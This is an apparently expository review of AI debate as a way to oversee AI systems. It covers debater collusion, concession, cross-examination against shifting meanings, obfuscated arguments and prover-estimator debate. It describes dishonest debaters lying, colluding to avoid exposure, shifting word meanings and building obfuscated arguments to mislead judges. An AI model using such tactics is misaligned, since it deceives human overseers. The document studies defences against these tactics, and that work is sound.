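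His figures are somewhat ambiguous, but they work if the debaters start out even and the 5% applies when the judge isn't confused. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, staying silent is worth 0.5. Mentioning the flaw gives a 55% chance of winning in the nine cases out of ten where the judge follows, which is worth 0.495 overall. A draw in the tenth case adds 0.05, for a total of 0.545, while a shared loss adds nothing and leaves the debater slightly worse off than staying silent.

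The example doesn't apply directly to Demski's scheme, which gives 0 for an unconvincing statement and has no penalty for confusing the judge. But Kovařík concludes more generally that once the debaters' payoffs no longer sum to a constant, they have a reason to protect their combined payoff, which pointing out flaws may reduce. He suggests imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people and asking whether the change would give them conflicting interests.

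Demski accepts that this is "quite relevant" to his game. In the kitten debate, both AIs would have scored 0 if the second had conceded immediately. He compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can gain one point by making the other lose two, except that his debaters take turns and can leave at any time.

Demski has a partial answer to the worry that debaters will collude. The developers could train each statement only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next statement. A debater trained this way would take an available point rather than pass it up in case its opponent returned the favour later. Demski therefore thinks that people who worry about collusion are treating the training process too much like a person. He allows that a model might develop longer-term aims and collude anyway, in which case the developers would need some other protection.

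### Silence with two meanings

Debaters can leave each other's lies unchallenged without colluding. Suppose a convincing false reply exists for almost every argument. A debater that rebuts a lie gains one point but may then lose two to such a reply, so it may prefer to resign, which lets its opponent lie safely. Honesty can also be stable in the same game, because a debater that expects an honest opponent can count on it to concede to a true rebuttal and reply to a false one. The game therefore has several equilibria, and the payoffs don't ensure that training will reach the honest one.

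Developers also can't tell these equilibria apart by seeing that a debate was short, because the second debater concedes at its first opportunity in both. In one, both debaters are honest and the second has nothing to object to, while in the other, both are deterred by the risk of false rebuttals.

Demski notes that early resignation also leaves less training data. The system needs practice at exposing dishonest objections, but these come late in a debate and debates rarely get that far. The shortage could be self-reinforcing. Debaters with little practice expose fewer lies, which lowers *q*, and if *q* falls below the threshold, lying becomes profitable. Demski expects the problem to be manageable, because the second debater has a reason to speak up whenever the first one plays badly. That is reassuring only if the second debater can already explain the flaw and withstand the reply.

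Letting the second debater resign, as in Demski's game, does have the advantage that both debaters can be honest. In a zero-sum debate where the first debater has already given the best answer, the second has to find a plausible lie. If developers one day had a tool for detecting deceptive reasoning inside a model, they could penalise all the deception it found in Demski's game, but not in the zero-sum debate, which requires one debater to lie. The advantage disappears if the rules require the second debater to give its own answer before it can resign.

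### Demski's retreat

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked on the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, questioned whether this required a new payoff. Demski had argued that under a zero-sum rule a beaten debater would keep inventing replies in the hope of having the last word. Shah agreed, but argued that the honest debater would still have the last word and win under the ordinary rules if honest arguments eventually reach a point that has no convincing false reply and the debate is long enough to get there.

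Demski's case therefore depended on convincing false replies always being available. Shah argued that, if they are, no way of scoring the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. The debaters make statements and see whether the judge accepts them, so if the judge can be led to reject any statement, true or false, the scores contain no information about which statements are true. The new payoff could even make things worse, because the first debater might lie and the second might concede for fear of a false reply, whereas a zero-sum payoff would give the second a reason to object.

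Demski tried to defend the scheme as an aid to training. He suggested that convincing lies might always exist but be harder to find than true rebuttals, so a system in training would settle into honesty before it learned to lie well. He then saw that this assumption also undermines the need for his payoff, since a dishonest debater that struggles to find convincing lies can't go on arguing forever. He conceded that the benefit he had claimed needs "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall", and added a note to his original proposal saying that the proposal gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring.

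Shah's objection seems right about perfect debaters. Imperfect debaters are a harder case because they only sometimes find a convincing lie. Demski's payoffs could give such a debater a reason to stop when it has nothing true left to say, which a zero-sum verdict never does. But they would do so only where true rebuttals survive more often than false ones, and ordinary debate should usually favour the truth there too. The payoffs would therefore probably end debates earlier and more honestly, but there is no strong reason to expect better verdicts.

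### Models that give way

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains debaters under Demski's payoffs. There is some evidence about what models do when they can concede, but most of it comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that models with no debate training often admitted that their assigned answer was wrong, even when told not to. They attributed this to the models' earlier training on human feedback. The admissions could raise the judge's accuracy, but the researchers treated them as a failure and rewrote the prompts to prevent them, for instance by adding a message in which the model repeated which answer it was defending. This made sense for their purpose, because a debate with such an admission doesn't show what happens when a debater tries to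 win with a wrong answer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) shows how much a concession can matter to a listener. In its experiments, a language model tried to persuade a person of an assigned position, with no opposing debater. On trials where the two disagreed, the model succeeded 71% of the time if it didn't concede and 8% if it did. Models conceded more often when the assigned position was false.

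Part of that drop probably reflects the questions themselves. One puzzle produced 48% of all the models' concessions. In it, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the solver must work out when it reaches half its ten-day size. The answer is day nine, and models told to argue for day five conceded 54% of the time. A falsehood this easy to expose would have been hard to defend anyway. The count of concessions is also incomplete, because some persuaders never argued for their assigned position, and the researchers' concession label covered only about a third of those cases.

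Elasky and colleagues ran proposer-critic debates in which critics were free to agree. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly agreed with wrong solutions, and less often invented objections to right ones. Even so, adding the critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in the three of five model pairings where debate helped. Elasky and colleagues didn't train the critics, so these results don't show how rewards would change the critics' willingness to agree.

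The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer. They gave some critics an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told them to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, and told others to present the strongest case against the solution. Both groups had the same adversarial reward. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and with either prompt they learned the same adversarial style and habit of nitpicking. The reward had overridden the instruction to confirm correct solutions, so a judge would need to interpret a concession from an early critic differently from one made by a late critic.

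Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than training the solver without a critic. A draw is only loosely similar to a concession, so this is weak evidence about Demski's scheme. In a more relevant test, they used known answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether by attacking a wrong solution or supporting a right one. The critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do so directly, so it was capable of learning when to agree. They suspect the difficulty lay with the judge, which may have been hard to persuade or given noisy feedback.

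## Stopping a debater from changing its meaning

A debater can change its position without conceding anything by keeping the same words and changing what it means by them. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem once their rules made debaters focus on one claim at a time. A dishonest debater would say something vague early on, then settle on whichever meaning was easiest to defend.

### One phrase, two meanings

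The trick has a simple logical form. A debater wants the judge to accept Y, and argues:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

Suppose a debater argues for Y in two steps: X is true, and X implies Y. The statement X can mean X1, which is true but doesn't imply Y, or X2, which implies Y but is false. The debater says it meant X1 when the opponent attacks the first step, and X2 when the opponent attacks the second. Each step looks fine to a judge who examines it alone, but no single meaning of X makes both steps work. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, where someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

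This is why the ranges in the debate about primes had to stay fixed. Suppose the debater that answered nine claims three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". When its opponent disputes the second count, it names 5 and 7. When its opponent objects that 5 was counted twice, it says that "between" excludes 5.

A harder case came up in the physics debates. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The water level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice does sink lower, so more of it is under water. "The iceberg's displacement increases" is therefore true if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but false if it means the ice and air together. The water would spill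 only if the combined displacement increased.

The honest debater can't just ask which of two meanings the other intended, because there are more than two. "Displacement" might refer to the volume under the waterline or to the effect of the iceberg's weight, and "weight" also has two meanings, because the air around the iceberg holds it up very slightly. Nobody can sort all of this out in a 250-character argument. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the contradiction to the judge didn't work reliably, even for a concept as ordinary as displacement. The judge also can't just penalise vagueness, because honest debaters are vague too.

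A debater that has to name its answer in advance, as in Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, can't change that answer, but it can still change what the words defending it mean. Beth Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that she had considered making debaters write down every claim they would later want to use. This was hopeless because nobody can list everything they might need to say to an opponent who is looking for gaps. Chelsea Voss then suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened next.

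### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues call this *cross-examination*. It works as follows:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The debate continues and narrows to one part of the argument.
3. An opponent that suspects a change of meaning writes a question about the earlier statement, in at most 200 characters.
4. The saved copy answers within the same limit, without seeing anything that came after the statement.
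5. The opponent can repeat the question a moderate number of times, say ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The question and answer take the place of an argument.

This is easy to do with a language model. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) suggest querying the same model with the earlier debate messages removed from its context.

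In effect, a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant just after making it. Suppose the opponent asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't tell which answer would help. If it says it meant only the ice, the opponent can accept that the displacement increases and deny that the water spills. If it says it meant the ice and the air, the opponent can point out that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If it avoids the question, the opponent can rephrase it and eventually show the judge that the copy is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues add that a debater that won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later.

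The copy might also answer at random. If it gives each of two meanings half the time, the chance that ten answers all agree is 1 in 512. Even if it gives one meaning just 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that this meaning appears at least once in ten answers.

The honest debater still has to know which part to attack, and being able to predict the copy's answers helps. Barnes and colleagues assume that it can predict them, because both debaters are copies of one model. A reader of their write-up objected that each copy might spend its effort on its own side of the argument and know little about the other's. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the model's internal computations, giving each access to what the other is planning. Sharing activations probably makes prediction easier, but it would have to work in trained models before anyone could rely on it.

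The theoretical case for cross-examination is stronger than the empirical one. Barnes and colleagues say it seems to help in practice, but they give worked examples and don't compare judges' accuracy with and without it.

### Proofs too long to write down

Cross-examination expands the class of problems that ideal debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to Barnes and Christiano. NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may itself be exponentially long, so for a 100-bit question it might have 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than anyone could write down. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and probably much more.

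To see what the saved copies add, suppose a liar claims a false result for a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps and uses more memory than the judge could ever read about. In an ordinary debate, the honest debater would ask for the memory's contents at the halfway point and attack whichever half contained the mistake, as in the prime-counting debate. But the liar can only give a vague description of so much memory. A huge number of exact contents may fit the description and follow from the first half, and a huge number of others may fit it and lead into the second half, even if none does both. This is the iceberg trick again, with too many possible meanings to rule out one by one.

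Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the liar, saved at the start, about any single bit of memory at any step. If the copy would answer all these questions consistently, the liar has in effect committed itself to the whole computation without writing it out. The honest debater works out which half of the computation contains the mistake, attacks that half, and repeats this *n* times until one step remains. That step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the liar gives the same bits as its saved copy would, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes one of them, the honest debater can show the judge the copy's answer.

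This proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In their later *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with practical limits can establish far less. They place the limit at MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to check in practice. Beyond that, an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake, and asking what the argument means won't help.

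Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that cross-examination, even without unlimited debaters, lets a judge check a computation of *T* steps in time proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question put to a human. In their protocol without cross-examination, the judge's time increases with the memory the computation uses. Separate copies of the debaters also help with questions about chance, where a dishonest debater could otherwise choose convenient "random" noise. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is random too.

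Cross-examination alone doesn't stop the slight shading of claims that Holland and colleagues describe, because the debater never has to contradict itself. They propose comparing the debater's probability estimates with human judgments over several consecutive rounds, to catch a bias too small to notice in a single round. This creates more work for the judge. It also limits the one strategy they studied but doesn't guarantee that the debater conveys nothing else.

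### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for their experiments.

In *backtracking*, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an opponent's earlier statement can return the debate to the round where the opponent made that statement. The opponent confirms what they meant, and both replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, each debater must have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which is as good as a commitment. But a debater who was about to lose could repeatedly claim to be surprised, so the method depends on good faith. Barnes and Christiano also wanted debaters to tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer.

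The other substitute uses *teams of two*. Alice debates Bob while their partners wait outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate and Bob's notes up to the original statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version, and readers soon found problems with it:

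- Alice's partner can guess correctly half the time by luck. A team with a 30% chance of winning the debate should therefore challenge at once, even if a wrong guess means losing.
- Alice's partner sees more of the debate than Bob's partner does, so Alice might make a challenge just to pass information to her own side.
- Bob's partner might predict how the debate will go and choose an answer that matches Bob's.

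One reader suggested having Bob and his partner answer a yes-or-no question separately, with Alice winning if they disagree. But Alice could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people would probably disagree about it. Bob and his partner could also agree beforehand to say yes to everything, which would work unless someone reversed the question for one of them.

Another reader compared the problem to a guessing game in which a player keeps changing the secret word to fit all the clues so far. A yes-or-no question might never expose this, but asking the partner to read the word from the player's notes would, because a player who hasn't settled on a word has nothing written down. *Debate update* describes a simpler team format, in which the partner answers the cross-examination questions directly and there is no guessing. This gives debaters a good reason to write clear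 notes, but poor notes can make an honest debater look inconsistent.

### A game that may never settle

Barnes and colleagues also worried about how cross-examination would affect training. They think the game may have no equilibrium, and they explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors. Two teams of two play, all four players are copies of each other, and a team loses if its members choose different moves. Teammates cannot coordinate in secret.

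If one team settles on rock, the other can predict this and play paper. The first team would then do better with scissors, and so on. Players of the ordinary game avoid being predicted by choosing at random, but two teammates who each chose at random would differ two times out of three. So neither team can be both unpredictable and consistent.

A dishonest debater has the same problem, because it wants all its saved copies to choose the same meaning without its opponent knowing which. An honest debater has less to hide, so this may be a problem mostly for dishonest ones. But self-play is supposed to move both debaters towards an equilibrium, and Barnes and colleagues warn that training might become strange or unstable if there isn't one.

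### Honest corrections and convenient ones

Honest debaters also change what they say. One reader pointed out that an honest argument might use *x* to mean 2 in one place and 4 in another, because the debater squared it in between. Whether cross-examination is fair to such a debater depends on what went wrong.

Suppose the debater that correctly says eight writes that there are three primes "below 5" and one from 6 to 10. Its opponent objects that only 2 and 3 are below 5. The debater replies that it meant to include 5, which sounds like the liar's trick with "between". But a saved copy of the debater hasn't seen the objection, so if the copy also says that it meant to include 5, the debater isn't making up an excuse.

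The rules don't make clear whether a debater may question a copy of itself. The outline by Barnes and colleagues mentions questioning only the other debater, while their detailed rules refer to whoever wrote the statement. The formal definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets each debater question copies of both. But if a debater could question its own copy ten times and show only the best answer, a liar that answered at random could also appear consistent, so the judge would need to see all ten answers.

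Whether a debater can correct a factual mistake depends on how the opponent words the objection. Suppose the debater listed the primes up to 10 as 2, 3, 5 and 9, and later realises that 9 should have been 7. The saved copy still gives 9, so cross-examination counts against the correction. If the opponent objects that 9 isn't prime, the debater can cede the point, but the rules only attach the objection to its argument and don't let it replace 9 with 7. If the opponent instead objects that there aren't four primes up to 10, the debater can challenge this and give the right list in the next round.

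Even then, the opponent can show the judge the old list. Under the judge's instructions, a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled, but the instructions don't mention sincere mistakes. Barnes and Christiano saw a similar problem in a debate about three icebergs. The honest side had the right answer but would probably have lost on a supporting claim it had chosen. They noted that the honest side "would need to backtrack and restructure" that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg. Their backtracking rule wouldn't have allowed this, because it applies when an opponent gives a surprising answer, not when a debater finds its own mistake.

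When challenged, the debater in the original iceberg debate might instead retreat to a weaker claim and say it was talking only about the ice. If its saved copy says it included the air, the opponent can expose the change. If the copy agrees it meant only the ice, the argument no longer shows that the water spills. The rules work well against a liar in both cases.

But a debater might have sincerely believed that the total displacement increased, then noticed the error and retreated to the true claim about the ice. Its saved copy would give the same answer as the liar's, and the judge would see the same contradiction, so cross-examination can show that a debater's meaning has changed but not why.

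The honest debater should stop claiming that the water spills, because that conclusion depended on the meaning it has given up, whereas the liar will probably keep claiming it. A judge could check for this difference without guessing at either debater's motives. For example, a rule could let debaters openly replace a claim, provided that they also reopen every step that relied on the old version. The rules of Barnes and colleagues have no such provision. Such a rule would help most with mistakes like listing 9 instead of 7, where the debater's answer still stands after the correction. A debater that gave up the claim that the water spills would also give up its answer, so it would still lose under the zero-sum payoff.

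Some later experiments forbid debaters from changing their answer at all. Carro and colleagues told their debaters, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." The same prompt includes an instruction to stay consistent with that statement until the end of the debate, but no instruction on what to do if debaters notice that one of their supporting claims is false.

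## Stating degrees of confidence when nobody can find the error

Conceding a claim, or cross-examining the debater that made it, helps only if somebody knows which claim is wrong. In the debate about primes, an honest debater could always tell which half of the range contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both debaters know contains a mistake, though neither can find it. The honest debater can then say only how likely each step is to be wrong.

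### One false claim out of two

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly test whether such a number is prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and supports this with the result of the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it is prime. It picks some number X and argues:

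1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

It chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely. (The second range should really stop at the square root of RSA-2048. One of the two primes must be larger than the root and the other smaller, so a debater could otherwise work out which claim was false.)

The honest debater knows from the test that one of the two claims is false but can't say which. If it always could, it could factor the number by making the same choice on smaller and smaller ranges. It can honestly give each claim only a 50% chance of being true. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges, ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false. The honest debater can then say only that each has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

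A long, sound argument looks very similar to the judge, because the dishonest debater can claim that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere without being able to say where. In both cases, one debater is certain of a step and the other gives it a small chance of being wrong. A step the judge checks will always be right in the sound argument and will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the obfuscated one. A judge with time to check hundreds of steps could tell the two apart, but could also read both arguments in full.

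A debater's failure to name a mistake also suggests that there isn't one, if the debater would easily have found a mistake in that kind of argument. Barnes and Christiano thought this would probably save the honest debater in the RSA example, because checking the proof of the test is plainly easier than factoring. They were more worried about arguments where the honest debater can't explain to the judge why a mistake would have been easy to find. One reader suggested a separate debate about whether the argument looked suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but said that an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, experience that is hard to turn into an argument.

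### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano also give a method in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is wrong. If A is true, the second step is wrong, because a true claim can't imply a false one. If A is false, only the first step is wrong, because in formal logic a false claim implies anything. The debater can then defend each step in the same way with new claims, which doubles the number of steps each time but still leaves only one wrong.

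A judge would notice if the debater kept bringing in unrelated claims, so in a real debate the debater would pick claims that an honest debater might plausibly make and that are about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this strategy worked for every physics question they were studying, including the iceberg problem. Their trees of honest arguments were also long, each reaching around 30 claims before they had expanded even half of it.

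This is good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments, but it is less clear how general the method is. Barnes said they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, and wrote in 2025 that the recipe might well not work for arbitrary claims.

### Paying for honest uncertainty

An honest debater that can offer only probabilities does badly if the judge simply picks the better answer. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the claim turns out to be true, as it will 98% of the time, the dishonest debater looks better because it was more confident. Training on wins would therefore teach both debaters to exaggerate.

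Barnes and Christiano's remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a debater gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, in units called nats. Scores are never positive, and closer to zero is better.

| Outcome | Chance | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% | Gain from exaggerating |
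|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | ln 0.98 = −0.0202 | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | 0.0201 |
| The claim is false | 2% | ln 0.02 = −3.912 | ln 0.0001 = −9.210 | −5.298 |

The average gain from exaggerating is

0.98 × 0.0201 − 0.02 × 5.298 = 0.0197 − 0.1060 ≈ −0.086.

The dishonest debater still scores higher in 98 debates out of 100, but loses so much in the other two that its average score is about 0.086 nats lower. This deters exaggeration only if developers train the debaters to maximise their average score. If developers turn each comparison of scores back into a win or a loss, exaggerating becomes advantageous again.

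The rule also needs a judge with very precise probabilities. The largest disagreement over a single claim in Barnes and Christiano's honest trees was between about 100% and 96%. Suppose the honest debater says 99.99%, its opponent says 96%, and the judge scores them using the judge's own probability. The honest debater gets the better score only if the judge is more than 99.3% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano say the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they think is probably unreasonable.

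Scoring alone also doesn't solve the obfuscation problem. Suppose the judge checks one of the 1,024 claims at random. The honest debater gave each claim a 1-in-1,024 chance of being false, and the dishonest debater gave each a one-in-a-million chance. The honest debater scores about 0.006 nats higher on average, but only because of the one debate in 1,024 where the judge happens to check the false claim. It scores slightly lower in all the others. Developers might therefore have to run thousands of debates on each question to see that the scores favour honesty.

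### Writing everything out

One way to avoid the problem is to require a debater to write out its whole argument in steps a person could judge, as in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. The opponent can then check each step and point to a wrong one. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, and the judge needs far less.

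The drawback is the length of the argument. If a debater splits a claim into *q* parts and repeats this for each part through *d* levels, the full argument has *q*ᵈ final claims. With 99 parts and three levels, that is 970,299 claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that doubly-efficient debate could settle such an argument with a single human judgement, but the debaters' work would still grow with *q*ᵈ, which is usually too much. A programmer working under these rules would have to document every part of a program so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

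### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into parts, but no longer ask the opponent to find the mistake. The *prover*, Alice, splits the claim. The *estimator*, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice then has to find a probability that is wrong. The protocol works as follows:

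1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The protocol draws a yes or no at random using Bob's probability. Alice earns a small starting reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims, and everyone knows the rule for combining their answers.
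4. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
5. The protocol draws one combination using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If Alice said "too low", she earns this number minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
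6. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for that subclaim with a higher stake.
7. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with four claims that must all be true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being true. He says that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. If the judge finds the claim true, she earns 0.25 times the stake, and if it is false, she loses 0.75 times the stake. Because she picked blindly, her average gain is

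0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Bob has done well enough against Alice without finding the mistake. If Alice knew where it was, she could pick a true claim and earn 0.25 every time. But Bob is meant to be about as capable as Alice, so he should then be able to find the mistake too and change his probabilities.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of claims because separate probabilities would misrepresent what he knows. Four independent claims, each 75% likely, would all be true 32% of the time, but Bob knows that at least one of these four is false. Barnes and Christiano had already encountered this problem, and had debaters give the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones were true. In the RSA example, the honest debater would give the first claim a probability of 50%, and the second a probability of 0% if the first is true.

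### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same method against a sound argument. Suppose Alice supports a true conclusion with 100 true claims, all of which are necessary. Bob lies, saying that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one of the claims is false, which gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice knows that every claim is true, but Bob's probability for each is only one percentage point too low, so she can win only 0.01 times the stake whichever one she challenges.

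Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be *stable*. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, however these errors are related, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most

*ρ* · *ε*.

The 100 necessary claims have *ρ* = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly wrong. An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, about 100 of those 400 would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. Each favourable study would need a 25% chance of being flawed for the majority to be certainly wrong, so *ρ* is about 4.

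Stability also explains why the stakes rise. Suppose Bob is wrong about a true claim by an amount *g* and keeps his probabilities for the subclaims consistent with that error. His probability for at least one subclaim must then be off by *g*/*ρ* or more. The protocol multiplies the stake by *ρ* in each round, so if Alice picks that subclaim, Bob has delayed the penalty for his lie without reducing it.

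The definition of stability has changed since 2025. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. The revised paper, dated July 2026, uses the separate probability of error in each subclaim, as above.

### What the theorems prove

One half of the main theorem protects honest provers. Suppose that Alice knows the answer to every subclaim that might come up, and that her argument is *ρ*-stable at every step. She can then expect a payoff of at least

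1 / *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹

against any Bob, however powerful, where *d* is the number of times the argument is split. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1/256.

The other half protects against dishonest provers, and it requires neither stability nor an Alice who knows the answers. For every strategy that Alice might use, some Bob limits her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*,

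where *η* is a margin of error that can be made smaller by giving Bob more computation. If Alice answers only 60% of questions correctly, her average in this example is at most 0.6/256 plus *η*. An Alice who answers everything correctly and meets the other conditions therefore does better, provided that *η* is less than 0.4/256.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that training should lead to correct answers if it reaches a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. If Alice's arguments meet both conditions on almost every question, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly, where *ε* depends on how often the conditions fail.

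This is a real advance on the earlier recursive debates, where Bob might have needed vastly more computation than Alice. But there are several large gaps between the theorem and a working system:

- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. It builds him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the truth, which is available only with an exponential amount of computation. Training would have to find him some other way.
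- Bob's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With four subclaims this factor is 4,096, and with ten it is about a billion. Alice therefore couldn't present 600 studies in one round, even though a majority of 600 studies is just the kind of stable argument the protocol needs.
- The guarantee is about averages over many questions. Alice could still do well with a wrong answer to a particular question.

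The paper trains no models. For experiments, it recommends keeping the general design, in which the prover chooses where to continue and the estimator only has to express reasonable uncertainty.

### Does this solve the original problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* in an online post. Barnes replied there that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. She and Christiano had asked how to tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one that looks the same. A judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated won't be fooled, but will also reject many sound ones. Barnes also pointed out that the stability requirement excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct.

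Irving agreed that the field needed more experiments, and said that later studies had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation. He also stressed that stability isn't enough, because Alice has to know how to answer her own subclaims. Otherwise, she could rewrite a question in a mathematical form that offered plenty of independent evidence, none of which she could evaluate. He didn't claim that the protocol solved Barnes's examples. The paper acknowledges that when an argument is unstable, the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones and rejects both.

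Barnes's objection therefore seems right. The protocol changes what happens when nobody can find the mistake, so that a delicate argument loses whether or not it is sound. That is the safer way to fail, but it gives a model little reason to learn true answers that it can defend only with delicate arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling some of these cases separately, for example by requiring computer-checkable proofs of any mathematical subclaims. This wouldn't help with the physics debates, where the arguments were long and fragile but not formal. Iterated amplification, which also divides questions into parts, has an equivalent problem.

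Another reader asked what happens if people make systematic errors. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses between them, so she could steer the debate towards claims the judge reliably gets wrong. Bob could predict the judge's error and copy it, but his probabilities might then contradict each other, which Alice could also exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem.

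### Sampling instead of estimating

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps the requirement for stable arguments but removes Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob first checks the argument's sensitivity, *ρ*, and Alice loses at once if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a claim the judge can settle directly.

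Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of published papers support a modelling assumption, when in fact no more than half do. She must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as supporting it. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding a mistake. If Alice instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single mistake could overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive to error.

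For less regular arguments, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the total weight, *ρ*, as small as possible while ensuring that any set of mistakes that would change the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. He then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim. Mathematicians call *ρ* the *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

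The paper proves three results:

- An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and keep the sensitivity within the limit at each step.
- If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ, whatever she does. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, that is at least once in 64 debates, and 191 debates would expose her with 95% probability.
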